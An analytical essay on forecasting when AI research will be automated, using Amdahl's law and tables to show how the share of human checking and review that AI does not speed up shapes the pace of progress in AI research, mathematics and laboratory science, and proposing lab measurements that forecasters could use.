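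Companies choose to keep some of the human work that limits how fast automated research can go. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its AI can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to speed up as much as its output of code and experiments. A company could go faster by letting AI make the decisions that people now make, but it would give up control.

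Both arguments are partly right. Rising yields reduce the number of checks, but each remaining check takes just as long, and labs may use the time they save to generate more candidates. For AI research over the next year or two, the argument that review will shrink looks stronger, because so much of the work is measured by a score. Where results depend on a physical experiment, there is a much stronger case that some minimum amount of review will remain.

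### What if the unaccelerated share halves each year?

Suppose that checking and other work that AI doesn't speed up make up 30 percent of a research process. Suppose also that AI makes the rest four times faster today, and that this speedup doubles every year. Amdahl's law then gives the speed of the whole process relative to research without AI.

| Years from now | Speed-up of the other work | Pace if the share stays at 30% | Pace if the share halves each year |
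|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 32 | 3.1 | 14.8 |

If the share stays fixed, the pace cannot exceed 3.3, and three years of very rapid improvement in AI raise it by only half. If the share halves each year, the pace rises sevenfold over the same period.

Assumptions about checking change the forecast date more when the milestone is further away. If we assume for simplicity that the pace changes only once a year, a milestone that needs six years of progress at the old pace arrives in about 2.5 years with a fixed share and 2.0 years with a halving share, a difference of about five months. A milestone that needs 20 years of progress arrives in 6.9 years or 3.4 years, respectively. Forecasters who disagree completely about checking could therefore give similar dates for an automated AI researcher but very different dates for AI that outperforms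 experts at nearly everything.

Both columns start at 2.1, so even a perfect measurement of today's pace would not tell us which future to expect. After a year, the paces would be 2.6 and 3.9. The gap between them is about as wide as METR's current interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, so distinguishing the two futures would probably take better measurements or more time.

The share of work that goes to checking differs by field. The shares below are invented, but their order reflects how each field checks its results. As before, the other work speeds up by 4 to 32 times.

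| Field and kind of result | Unaccelerated share now | Pace now | In three years, fixed share | In three years, share halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, proofs that a computer accepts | 10% | 3.1 | 7.8 | 23.1 |
| Mathematics, results that people understand | 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| AI research | 30% | 2.1 | 3.1 | 14.8 |
| Laboratory science | 70% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 8.6 |

In mathematics, the forecast depends on what counts as a result. Someone forecasting how many open problems will have a Lean proof by 2028 can almost ignore human reading if formal statements of the problems already exist. A forecast of how much mathematicians will understand must assume that reading and explanation take a large share of the work. That share will probably fall because AI can write better explanations, but people will still have to learn from them.

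AI researchers can test many small questions quickly, but a few important ones take much longer. A lab can compare hundreds of changes on small models, then has to wait for a large training run to find out whether the best ones still help. If AI gets good at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, the share of work spent on checking could fall sharply.

Halving the share each year looks least plausible in laboratory science, where faster robots can't speed up a tumor's growth or shorten a two-year test of a drug's safety. The better hope is to need fewer experiments, because AI can pick candidates that are more likely to work. In a survey by Liao and colleagues, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, most often because it would finish research tasks faster. But finishing other tasks faster may change very little for a biologist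 who already has a long queue of untested drugs.

### What a forecaster should ask for

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure. Five numbers from inside a lab would help more than another benchmark score.

| Measurement | Earlier date if | Later date if |
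|---|---|---|
| Share of the research process that AI does not speed up, every quarter | It keeps falling | It stays flat or grows |
| Growth in computing for experiments | It stayed on trend, so AI explains more of the acceleration | It rose well above trend |
| How often reviewers change an AI's decision, and whether the change helps | They seldom improve on it | They often prevent a failure |
| Blind expert grades on work with no automatic score | They rise as fast as benchmark scores | They lag behind |
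| What researchers would give up to keep their AI, compared with having none | Most of their team or computing | A small part of either |

The trend in the unaccelerated share would shift distant forecast dates the most, as the example shows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of November 2026 already has a section on how its researchers divide their time. OpenAI could make this more useful by separating review from other work and publishing the same breakdown every quarter. For forecasts of the next year or two, the figure on experiment compute matters more, because it would help show how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. Anthropic could supply that figure without another study.

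The figures on reviewers should be tested with an experiment. A lab could let AI decide alone on a random half of its small projects, have experts decide on the rest, and compare the results after three months. If the two halves did equally well, the lab could drop most of the expert review, and forecasters would have good reason to predict an earlier date for automated research.

An increase in the amount of code a lab produces should barely change forecasts of when research will be automated, because a lab could get the same increase by no longer reading its code. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer how much faster researchers work from how much more code Anthropic now produces. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as design and review, and that work used to take half of people's time, instant coding could at most double the output. A larger increase would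 mean either that AI had sped up the other work too or that people were doing less of it for each line of code.
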